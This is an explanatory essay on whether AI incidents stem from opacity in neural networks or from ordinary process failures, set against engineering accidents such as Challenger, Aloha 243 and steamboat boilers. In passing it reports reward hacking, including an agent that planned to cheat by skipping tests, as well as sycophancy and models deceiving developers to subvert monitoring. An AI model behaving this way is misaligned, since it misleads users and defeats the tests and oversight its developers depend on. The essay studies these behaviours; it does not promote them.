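# Do AI incidents happen because no one understands neural networks?

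## What a missing mechanism is and what the question asks

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted seriously outside its intended use. Most systems now called AI are neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data. No accepted theory predicts how a trained network will behave. Some people conclude that every AI incident happens partly because this theory is missing, which would make AI different from bridges and aircraft. Others think most incidents come from ordinary failures of testing, release and communication.

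Older technologies have failed in both ways. In June 1975, Eastern Airlines Flight 66 crashed while trying to land at New York's JFK airport. The meteorologist Tetsuya Fujita suspected a microburst, a violent downdraft only a few hundred yards wide. Most researchers then believed that downdrafts lost much of their force before reaching the ground, according to the US National Science Foundation's *Discovery of Microbursts Leads to Safer Air Travel*. Radar first recorded a microburst in May 1978. In June 2023, the Titan submersible imploded on a dive to the Titanic, killing five people. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), the operator, OceanGate, failed to investigate known anomalies in the hull after its 2022 expedition and did not act on data from its own monitoring system. Undiscovered physics had little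 to do with the loss, and the chair of the investigating board called the deaths preventable.

### How developers make a chatbot or an agent

A neural network is a very large arithmetic procedure. It turns text into numbers, passes them through layers of simple units that multiply and add, and turns the result back into text. Each connection between units has a strength, its *weight*, and a large model has billions of weights. Training sets these weights without anyone choosing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training, which overlap in practice.

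The longest stage is pretraining. Developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, start the network with random weights, and have it predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). If the network gave the true next word a probability *p*, its error on that example is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near 1 and very large when *p* is near 0. An algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts that weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

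Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

A score is only an approximate measure of what developers want. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score, in training or testing, in a way the designers did not intend. For example, if developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, the agent can earn the reward by fixing the program, but it might also earn it by stopping the tests from checking anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning during an evaluation included a plan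 to cheat by skipping tests. Human ratings have a similar weakness, because users may prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Training on their ratings can encourage *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

Developers then build a product around the model. They add a system prompt (standing instructions for every conversation) and filters for harmful material. They can also turn the model into an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal by acting on computers or online. To do this, they give it tools, such as a web browser, and software called scaffolding that passes information between the model and the tools. Before release, they usually run evaluations, which are tests of the model's abilities or behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do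 not reliably predict what happens in real use. After release, developers monitor the system and update it.

No one ever writes down what a language model will do in a particular conversation. When ordinary software deletes the wrong file, a programmer can usually find the line of code responsible, but a language model has no such line. Its developers write the training program, choose the data and decide what earns a reward, and the model's behaviour follows from the weights that training produces. Models learn their own strategies for solving problems, which "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, describes networks as grown more than designed.

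### Opacity, mechanism gaps and process failures

*Opacity* means that people cannot tell from a network's numbers why it produces a given output. This is different from secrecy, because a developer can inspect every weight and record every calculation. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore calls networks structurally transparent even though their inner workings elude understanding. The computer scientist Alan Fern made the same point in a 2017 Scientific American article, *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, saying that a full trace of every unit in a network would be an honest explanation that no human could interpret. The philosophical term "epistemic opacity" is older than the current models. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces it to Paul Humphreys, who introduced it in a discussion of computer simulations.

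People can fail to understand at least two things about a network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes *prediction opacity*, which concerns why a trained network gives a particular output for a particular input, from *learning opacity*, which concerns how training produced that network. Progress on one need not bring progress on the other. For example, a developer might establish that a batch of training data causes a bad habit without knowing which internal computations produce it. Researchers have partial explanations of how language models work internally, but only for processes simpler than the models' most impressive abilities, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

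An incident is a *mechanism gap* if explaining or foreseeing it requires a causal regularity that no one had established beforehand. "Mechanism" has a weaker meaning here than it often has in philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition, in which a complex system produces a behaviour through "the interaction of parts according to direct causal laws". Here, "Rewarding agreement makes models more sycophantic" would be enough if experiments supported it, even with no account of the units involved. Much of the disagreement about AI incidents depends on which definition people use, because anyone who requires an account of the parts will find gaps almost everywhere.

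A *process failure* is a failure to test, decide, configure, monitor or communicate that people could have avoided with knowledge already available.

Opacity does not by itself make an incident a mechanism gap. Joel Dudley, a biomedical researcher whose team built a network to forecast diagnoses, told Scientific American that many drugs are black boxes too, and that opacity worried him less so long as clinical trials could show a system to be safe. If a trial reveals a side effect and a hospital ignores the warning, the hospital has failed whether or not any chemist can explain the side effect. A mechanism gap can also occur without an opaque machine, as it did with Flight 66, where the missing regularity was in the weather.

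Official definitions of "incident" also differ over events that do no harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts near misses, while the OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents mainly by harm that has occurred. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, covers some events without injury. One is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, though the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Counts of incidents may therefore differ on whether to include an agent that gets out of a test environment and damages nothing. The broad definition at the start of this section includes it.

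### Four levels of cause

Investigators can look in several places for the cause of one event. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent refunds a purchase that the shop's rules exclude from refunds.

A *circuit-level explanation* would identify the features and connections in the network that made the refund the most likely next action. A *training-level explanation* would identify the data and rewards that led to this behaviour. Perhaps raters had given high scores to conversations that ended with a contented customer. The surrounding software and configuration might also contain a cause, such as an account that allowed refunds of any size or a system prompt without the rule. Other causes are organisational, such as a manager launching the agent before anyone had tried it on difficult customers.

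All of these can be true together. Ezell and colleagues base their framework for agent incidents on a chain of causes, with training data, learning methods, system prompts and scaffolding as separate links. They borrow this idea from safety-critical fields such as aviation, where one widely used scheme traces the pilot's unsafe act back through preconditions and supervision to the organisation. A simple counterfactual test does not identify one level as the cause. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) counts a mismatch between an AI system and workers' preferences as causal if the incident would not have occurred without it. By that standard, the shop's reward scheme, its account permissions and its hasty manager may each be a cause of the same refund.

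### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that AI incidents happen because no one understands neural networks can mean three things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

- The total claim: every AI incident is wholly a mechanism gap. One incident that investigators can explain with established regularities, and that known precautions would have stopped, is enough to refute it.
- The partial claim: every AI incident is partly a mechanism gap, whatever else went wrong. Counting process failures cannot refute this, because the claim allows for them. It depends on whether a factor present in every case, as oxygen is in every fire, deserves to count as a cause.
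- The presumptive claim: investigators should treat an incident as a mechanism gap until someone shows otherwise. This is a rule about the burden of proof, and people can defend it without believing that most incidents are gaps.

European law already assigns some burdens of proof. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers liability for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer is exempt if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The recitals, in the Council of the European Union's text, define this state as the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. They call the exemption the "development risk defence" and allow member states to restrict it.

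On the directive's wording, opacity alone would be a weak excuse for a company. To be exempt, the company has to prove that no one had the knowledge to discover the defect, and testing can uncover a defect that no theory explains. Technical complexity can also help the claimant. If it makes a defect or its link to the damage excessively hard to prove, a claimant who shows that the defect or link is likely can have the court presume it, and the company may then rebut the presumption. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

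### Four working tests

The following tests are working tools for sorting cases and do not come from any standard or earlier study. The result for an incident can be clear on one test and unclear on another.

*Was this kind of failure known beforehand?* Knowledge counts if it was accessible to the field, as in the European directive. Otherwise a company could create a mechanism gap by not reading the literature. The answer also depends on how broadly the failure is described. "Agents sometimes exceed their instructions" covers nearly anything an agent might do, while a description that includes every detail makes any event unprecedented. A fair description is one that a competent team could have used to know what to look for.

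*Would an available measure have prevented it without new theory?* Experiments can sometimes answer this. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuild reported agent incidents offline in two versions that differ only in the hazard that the report blames. In one rebuild a coding agent works on a project whose tests use a live company database; in the control the same tests use a temporary one. For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is

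τ(*M*) = Pr(harm, with the hazard in place) − Pr(harm, with the hazard removed).

The experimenters set the hazard themselves, and they run each version many times because a model's decisions vary from run to run. If the harm nearly disappears in the control, then removing the hazard works, and it requires no knowledge of the network's interior. Whether this measure was *available* depends on what the operator could have known and afforded at the time.

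*Can investigators say why this model did it and a similar one did not?* An account that fits both models equally well is incomplete. Wang and colleagues can measure how often two models cause harm under identical conditions, but this does not explain why the rates differ. The explanation might lie in the models' training, the details of which developers often keep private, so outsiders may fail this test for lack of access when the developer could pass it.

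*Does the explanation predict new cases?* People can find a plausible story for almost any event after it happens. Fujita's account of Flight 66 implied that radar should find microbursts in other storms, and a field project in Illinois in 1978 found about 50. An explanation of an AI incident should likewise predict which other models will misbehave, or which change in training will stop the misbehavior, before anyone has checked.

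Answering yes to the first two questions points to a process failure, and answering no to the last two points to a mechanism gap. An incident can have both, because the first concerns what people did with the knowledge they had and the second concerns how much knowledge there was. Most of the cases in the resulting table come from engineering.

| | Process sound | Process unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism known | A side effect that a drug's makers understood, measured and disclosed, and that harms a patient anyway | Titan submersible, 2023 |
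| Mechanism unknown | Eastern Airlines Flight 66, 1975 | Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940 |

Flight 66's placement in its cell is based on what meteorologists then believed about downdrafts, not on everything the crew and controllers did that day. Such cases are close to what the scholar John Downer calls epistemic accidents, which happen because accepted engineering knowledge was wrong or incomplete.

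The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, twisted apart in a fairly light wind on 7 November 1940. Its design fully met the requirements of accepted theory, according to the state transport department's history, *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*. The official investigators found that engineers understood little about aerodynamic forces on such bridges, which is a mechanism gap. Yet four months later J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering, reviewed more than a century of suspension-bridge failures and argued that the profession had simply forgotten its earlier trouble with wind. Excell's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* describes a 1941 report in *The Engineer* that helps explain the lapse. The magazine said nobody had realised that forces which wrecked lighter, shorter bridges would affect one of this size. The old failures could have prompted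 wind-tunnel tests, but they could not have supplied the theory. Wind-tunnel testing of new designs is now routine, although experts still disagree about parts of the explanation for the collapse.

A mechanism can also change rows while the hazard stays the same. Microbursts were a mystery in 1975, but by the early 1980s researchers had identified them and were developing pilot training and radar warnings. *The Weather Never Sleeps*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, recounts that neither the Federal Aviation Administration nor much of the industry saw a need for a major effort until August 1985, when a microburst brought down a Delta Air Lines jet at Dallas-Fort Worth. By then the danger was known, and the aviation authorities had been slow to act on it.

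## Engineering accidents with known and unknown mechanisms

The idea that AI incidents are unlike older accidents depends on the premise that the designers of aircraft, rockets and boilers had adequate theory, and that accidents happened when somebody failed to apply it. The Titan submersible accident fits that description, but several of the best-studied accidents fit it only in part.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

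On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet during a short flight from Hilo to another Hawaiian island. The accident killed a flight attendant and injured 65 people, but the pilots managed to land. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer reconstructs the causes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report.

The trouble began in the factory, where Boeing joined the overlapping aluminium sheets of the aircraft's skin with rivets and an epoxy glue that came on a refrigerated tape. The bond was weaker if the tape was too cold when workers applied it, because of condensation, or if it warmed up too soon, because the glue started to set early. Salt water got into the gaps, corroded the sheets and forced them apart. This put extra stress on the rivets, and fatigue cracks (cracks that grow under repeated loading) formed in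 the metal.

Engineers already knew that some early 737s had flaws of this kind and that their skins cracked. They thought the cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. They also trusted the fuselage's fail-safe design, in which straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A tear was supposed to turn when it reached a strap, and the skin would then flap open around one panel and let the air out safely. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches, but on Flight 243 many tiny cracks along a line of rivets suddenly joined into a longer one, which the straps could not contain.

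Boeing had tested the fuselage extensively. It expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so it drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. It also pressurised and depressurised a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks. But that half-section was new, properly bonded and tested in a dry laboratory. The aircraft in the accident dated from 1969, had poor bonds and flew in Hawaii's warm, salty air. Boeing later tested an old airframe too, but its bonds were sound and it had not been flying around Hawaii. Because Boeing designed the tests around the number of pressurisations, they were unlikely to reveal the combined effects of poor bonds, age and warm, salty air.

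Downer counts Flight 243 as an epistemic accident because the engineers had reasonable grounds for the assumptions that proved wrong. He argues more generally that no test can reproduce every condition of real use, so engineers have to judge which conditions matter. They make that judgement using the same theories the test is supposed to check, so a mistake in those theories can affect both the design and the test.

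One objection to this reading of the accident is that better inspections might have found the cracks. The Safety Board criticised Aloha's maintenance programme as "deficient". The airline answered that it had complied with all the relevant federal requirements and that its practices were not unusual. Downer sides largely with the airline. He notes that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, that any maintenance operation looks messy up close, and that the report led to few if any sanctions. He adds that his thesis does not need this example, because if some accidents come from mistaken beliefs, and even the best-founded beliefs may be mistaken, then some epistemic accidents must exist.

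That argument supports the category, but it doesn't establish whether Flight 243 belongs in it. Engineers knew that these fuselages could crack, but they had not foreseen how abruptly the cracks could link up. The accident is probably best classed as a gap in understanding of the mechanism, together with a disputed process failure.

### Epistemic accidents and normal accidents

Downer developed his idea partly in response to another sociologist, Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some disasters are unavoidable for a different reason. In a *normal accident*, several small faults combine in a way nobody expected. Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A blocked water filter leaked moisture, which tripped valves in the cooling system. Backup valves happened to be closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light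 that would have shown this. A relief valve then malfunctioned, and its indicator light misled the operators. Each of these faults was ordinary, and engineers could not build a plant free of all such faults.

Perrow expected accidents like this in systems that are both complex, meaning that many parts interact in ways that are hard to see, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to step in. With billions of possible combinations of faults, a billion-to-one coincidence is likely to happen somewhere. Downer contrasts the two kinds of accident on five points.

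| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can people foresee it? | No, because each fault looks like the minor faults that occur every day | No, because the mistaken belief appears well founded |
| Where is it likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again? | Probably not in the same form | Probably, until someone corrects the belief |
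| Does it challenge engineering theory? | Rarely, since everyone knows that valves stick | Yes |
| Does it teach engineers much? | Little, except that such coincidences happen | A great deal |

The de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, shows why recurrence matters. One broke up over water in 1954, and investigators could not work out the cause. A second was lost in the same way within months, and they then traced the failures to stress at the corners of the windows. By the same reasoning, an AI incident caused by a mistaken belief about training should recur in models with similar training and stop once developers correct the belief. An incident caused by a freak combination of circumstances would probably not follow this pattern.

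Neither Perrow nor Downer thought that his own category covered most accidents. Perrow did not count the Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl disasters as normal accidents. Downer, who has done the most to describe accidents caused by missing knowledge, allows that many accidents, perhaps most, come from avoidable organisational errors.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The accident happened because an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the solid rocket boosters, failed. A presidential commission under William Rogers learned that NASA had kept launching shuttles despite recurring damage to these seals, and that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch the night before because of the cold. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly broken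 safety rules to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2024) gives a different account in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, based on the commission's archives and her own interviews.

Engineers first found damage to the shuttle's O-rings in 1981, when they had expected none. They believed they had found and fixed the problem, and the next flight came back undamaged. When damage returned on later flights, tests indicated that a second ring in each joint would hold if the first one failed, and the engineers classed the design as an acceptable risk. They gradually accepted more damage, a process Vaughan calls normalising deviance. The shuttle was a new kind of vehicle, so engineers expected surprises in every part, and they learned most about it by examining the hardware that returned from flights.

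The engineers could not quantify the effect of cold. The forecast for the launch was colder than for any earlier flight. Thiokol's engineers proposed a lower limit of 53 °F (about 12 °C), because the coldest launch until then had been at that temperature and had suffered the most O-ring damage. They prepared their charts in a hurry so that everyone could decide before ground crews began fuelling the shuttle at half past midnight. Some of them wrote the final recommendation without seeing the data that others were still working on, so some of the charts contradicted the proposed limit.

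During a teleconference between 34 people at three sites, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected that the analysis relied on flawed evidence and that the limit would apply to every later launch and delay many of them. Thiokol's staff broke off for a private discussion, in which four managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When Marshall then asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. People at the other sites, who had been preparing to cancel the launch, did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

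Downer has suggested that Challenger may also have been an epistemic accident. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), he argues that a complex machine always departs from predictions in many small ways, and that engineers could not have known in advance which departure would be fatal. This describes the early flights reasonably well, but it is a poorer fit for the evening before the launch. By then, the engineers had identified the component that would fail and were worried about the cold, so they did not need to understand how cold affects rubber to postpone the launch.

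According to Vaughan, NASA would not delay a launch unless data clearly showed a serious threat to safety. Under that rule, the lack of data on how the seals behaved in the cold favoured launching. If Thiokol had been required to show that the seals would work, the same lack of data would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit earlier shuttles and caused minor damage to their tiles. Shields explains in *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales* that managers took this to mean the shuttle could survive such impacts. They gave little thought to what a slightly different impact might do. Engineers asked for satellite photographs of the damage, but mission managers refused. The official investigation concluded that NASA had never fixed the causes of the Challenger accident.

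### Steamboat boilers

Explosions on American steamboats remained a mystery for much longer. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that they killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. One popular theory was that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Another was that water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. A magazine was still rebutting a theory of "explosive electricity" in March 1872, according to the trade archive *Boiler Explosions*.

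In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, set out to test such theories. The US Treasury agreed to fund the experiments, which would cost about $1,500, in the first federal grant for private research. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the investigators built a small boiler from a glass cylinder, with thermometers and a water gauge, and a larger one of iron. When they injected water into an overheated boiler, the steam pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. They also burst boilers in a quarry by raising the pressure gradually, which disproved the rivermen's belief that only a sudden rise could cause an explosion.

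The hydrogen theory also failed. John G. Burke's 1966 history, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, credits the Institute with proving that water did not decompose in the boiler. With the exotic causes ruled out, more ordinary ones remained, such as metal weakened by repeated overheating. The Institute also upheld the common belief that negligent or incompetent engineers, the men who ran the engines, caused many explosions. *Boiler Explosions*, a nineteenth-century Scientific American article, argued that either the conditions for running a boiler safely were too complicated for anyone to meet, or "gross culpability" was behind nine-tenths of explosions.

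Engineers also lacked important knowledge, as the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson stresses in an essay in the IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). They quickly learned how steam behaved in an engine's cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, yet the number of explosions kept rising. According to Leveson, this was because nobody fully understood what happened inside a boiler until well after the middle of the century. She also blames engineers for misjudging the engines' operating conditions and the skill of their operators. The Franklin Institute found that steam pressure could force some of the metals out of a meltable alloy used in one of the safety devices, which made the alloy a less reliable safeguard.

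Even so, some useful precautions were possible without this science. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia failed to establish why boilers exploded, but it recommended that every boiler have two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and be tested for strength, as gunmakers tested barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the Moselle killed at least 150 people near Cincinnati, but the law gave inspectors no criteria and made them depend on a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Congress did not require a locked safety valve and a yearly pressure test, at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure, until 1852. The 1852 law also created a federal inspection service and let its inspectors license engineers.

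Burke told this as a story of an unregulated industry that failed until government stepped in. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, checked that story against estimates of traffic on the western rivers. They found that explosions per million person-miles fell from 0.080 in 1825 to 0.010 in 1850, before the stricter law. On their figures, the number of explosions still rose from about 4 to about 16 over the same period because traffic grew more than thirtyfold, so the falling rate is consistent with Leveson's rising count.

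Langlois and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to gradual changes by craftsmen. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where a boat would stop but keep its fires burning. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped too, and the water could sink dangerously low. A separately powered pump, which came into wide use shortly before 1852, solved this problem. Rivermen knew that low water went with explosions but could not explain why, and under the weak definition of a mechanism, knowing that causal regularity was enough.

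The economists detected no effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, however, the rate fell sharply, to 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, while the earlier trend predicted 0.0095. The economists acknowledge that something else may have contributed to the drop.

Accusations of negligence also need some caution, because the accusers could be wrong about the remedy. After the steamboat Knoxville blew up in New Orleans in December 1850, the captain of a nearby boat complained that the Knoxville's engineer had refused that day to buy a pamphlet on explosions. Cadwallader Evans, who wrote the pamphlet, had also invented a safety device that the captain wanted the government to make compulsory. According to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), the Treasury had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. The device apparently did not work well, and the engineers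 it was meant to supervise called it "humbug". Their opposition had ended its use by the early 1860s.

### How airliners became reliable without complete theory

Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that engineers could not have achieved modern aviation's success through calculation, though it may look like a clear case of theory and calculation working. Regulators want each safety-critical system in an airliner to run for more than a billion hours, on average, before it fails. Demonstrating that with a single test unit would take about 114,000 years, and running many units side by side does not shorten the time enough.

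Engineers therefore test parts to a lower standard and calculate the rest from redundancy, meaning the use of spare parts that can take over. Suppose a part has a probability *p* of failing during a certain period, and a second, identical part can do its job. The probability that both fail is

Pr(both fail) = *p* × *q*,

where *q* is the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed. If the failures are independent, *q* equals *p*. With *p* = 0.0001, the chance that both fail is then 0.00000001, or one in a hundred million. But suppose the second part fails in 1% of the cases where the first does. The chance that both fail becomes one in a million, which is a hundred times worse. Birds fly in flocks, for instance, so an event that damages one engine may well damage the other. The calculation depends on *q*, and engineers can no more measure *q* to the necessary precision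 than they can measure the reliability of the whole system.

Some historians of engineering think this sort of worry is overdone because engineers want things that work rather than perfect knowledge, and most of what they make does work. Downer accepts this for most technology, but he argues that a claim about a billion hours of operation leaves almost no room for error, so small doubts about a test matter even though they would not elsewhere.

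Yet service records confirm that airliners do reach such levels. Downer's explanation is that regulators rely much less on the calculations than they appear to. They look at how earlier aircraft have performed and check that the changes in a new one are unlikely to make it worse. This works because manufacturers change their designs very slowly. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. The industry also investigates failures thoroughly and corrects the design, and the lessons remain useful because the next aircraft is so similar.

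Concorde, the supersonic airliner, departed from this pattern. Its wings, alloys and cruising altitude were all new to civil aviation. It had only one fatal crash in 27 years, but there were just 14 aircraft in service and they made about 50,000 flights in total. Downer calculates that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. A single crash is not enough to establish a precise rate, but the case shows that a long period without accidents is weak evidence of safety when few aircraft are flying.

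### What remains of the contrast with AI

Engineers have often worked without an adequate theory. By the 1870s, they had carefully recorded how various alloys failed from metal fatigue, but the causes were still poorly understood. A century later, fatigue could still surprise the makers of the 737. Neural networks are therefore not unique in lacking a theory that predicts their behavior.

Aviation still differs from AI in narrower ways. It makes up for incomplete theory with long experience of designs that hardly change, while AI developers replace their models too quickly to build up a comparable record. Investigators of Flight 243 could also examine the cracked metal and tell other airlines what to look for. To be equally useful, a finding about one neural network would have to apply to other models, including ones trained differently.

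The history of engineering does not show what share of AI incidents are mechanism gaps. Downer writes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that when an airliner fails because of something its manufacturer did, the cause is almost always a mistaken but reasonable belief. He therefore found it very strange when a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out the bolts. Mechanism gaps are prominent in aviation partly because manufacturers have learned to prevent simpler mistakes. A young industry would probably make more simple mistakes, but also hold more mistaken beliefs, because its technology is new.

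Precautions can work whether or not anyone knows the mechanism of a failure. In July 1998, workers at a laboratory in Idaho were about to service electrical equipment in a room with a carbon dioxide fire-suppression system, which they had disabled through its software. When the power went off, the system released its gas without warning, and one worker died. Shields reports that the control panel sometimes sent a stray signal as it switched to its batteries, a fault so intermittent that investigators struggled to reproduce it. Only a single valve, controlled by the panel, separated the workers from the tanks, and the breathing equipment was some distance away in a locked cabinet. A physical lock on the gas supply would have protected the workers, even though nobody knew about the fault.

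## Whether missing theory counts as a cause

In the Idaho laboratory, a stray signal and a missing lock both contributed to a worker's death. It is less clear whether ignorance of the signal was also a cause. People who attribute AI incidents partly to the lack of a theory of neural networks face the same difficulty, because they are counting an absence as a cause.

### The argument step by step

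The argument for the partial claim, that every AI incident is partly a mechanism gap, goes like this:

1. No accepted theory predicts how a trained network will behave.
2. An AI incident is behaviour that nobody predicted.
3. If people had such a theory, they would have predicted the behaviour and prevented it.
4. So every AI incident happens partly because the theory is missing.

People often leave out step 3, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

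In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the lack of understanding of neural networks "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He argues that because of it, developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour they did not intend, and they struggle to rule it out. They add filters to stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help, but they can only discover that a particular trick works by finding it in practice.

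Amodei's claim is weaker than step 4. He thinks that many of the risks of generative AI, though not necessarily all, are ultimately consequences of opacity. His historical claim is too strong if it means that earlier engineers had adequate theories, because boilermakers and aircraft designers often did not. Those engineers did know how their machines worked when nothing was wrong, whereas the developers of a language model cannot explain in detail even its successes. Medicine has a precedent for this, since doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise moods for half a century and are still not sure why it works.

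Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that people may never be able to explain neural networks fully, but that engineers could still make them fairly predictable. He draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*, which is that for some systems, even someone with perfect information about the rules has to work through every step to find out what happens. If networks are like this, the theory in step 3 may be impossible, and blaming an incident on its absence would explain little, because no one could have had it. The only way to predict what a network will do would be to test it by running it in advance.

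Whether incidents are behaviour that nobody predicted depends on the definition of an incident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda that Amodei co-wrote, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems. If an incident must surprise the designers, step 2 is true, but the conclusion covers only surprising incidents. If an incident is any event in which an AI system caused harm, step 2 is false. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) points out that the automated cars in two fatal crashes were effectively in public testing, and that people expected such cars to fail. Nobody predicted the time and place of either crash, just as nobody knew on which dive the Titan would implode.

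Even if a theory existed, people might not use it to prevent incidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test run by the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank. The test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and the department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

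A narrower claim avoids these problems. When an AI system surprises competent people who would have heeded a warning, their lack of knowledge seems to have helped cause the incident. Critics object to this version too.

### Opacity as a standing condition

Neural networks are as opaque when they translate a letter correctly as when they delete the wrong files. Opacity is therefore a *standing condition*, a factor present whether or not things go wrong, like oxygen in a room that catches fire. A critic can reasonably ask how opacity could explain why one task failed and another succeeded.

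This objection follows the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which *Mill's Methods of Induction* quotes. The method compares a case in which something happens with a case in which it does not, where the two differ in only one circumstance. That circumstance is the effect, the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause. Opacity is always present in both cases, so the method never identifies it as a cause.

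The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré reached a similar conclusion by studying how people ordinarily talk about causes. According to Lipton's summary in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), they hold that a necessary factor is a cause only if it is a voluntary act or something abnormal. On this view, arson can be a cause of a house fire and brake failure a cause of a car crash, but the oxygen in the house and the car's running engine are not causes, even though they were also necessary.

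Lipton thought abnormality was the wrong test for a cause. People who ask for a cause usually have a comparison in mind and want to know what made the difference. Oxygen explains a fire in a laboratory if the comparison is with laboratories that exclude oxygen. Hart and Honoré themselves discussed a famine in India that a peasant blames on drought and a world food authority blames on the government's failure to build up reserves. On Lipton's account, the drought explains why the famine came that year rather than another, while the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than a country that had them.

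Opacity cannot explain why an agent deleted a customer's files on Tuesday after doing the same job properly on Monday, because the agent was opaque on both days. But it might explain why agents delete files unexpectedly more often than payroll software does. An engineer repairing one agent and a regulator comparing technologies could therefore both be right while disagreeing about whether opacity was the cause.

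Lipton also required a cause to make its effect significantly more likely. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and then collides with a lorry at a junction. Without the earlier speeding, the car would have reached the junction at a different moment and missed the lorry. Yet the speeding did not make a collision there more likely, so people would not call it a cause. By this standard, the claim that opacity causes incidents needs evidence that opaque systems fail more often than well-understood systems doing the same work.

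A case from medicine suggests that AI incidents sometimes do happen because no one understands neural networks. A neural network that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death ranked people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept their death rate low. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed care could have sent them home. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

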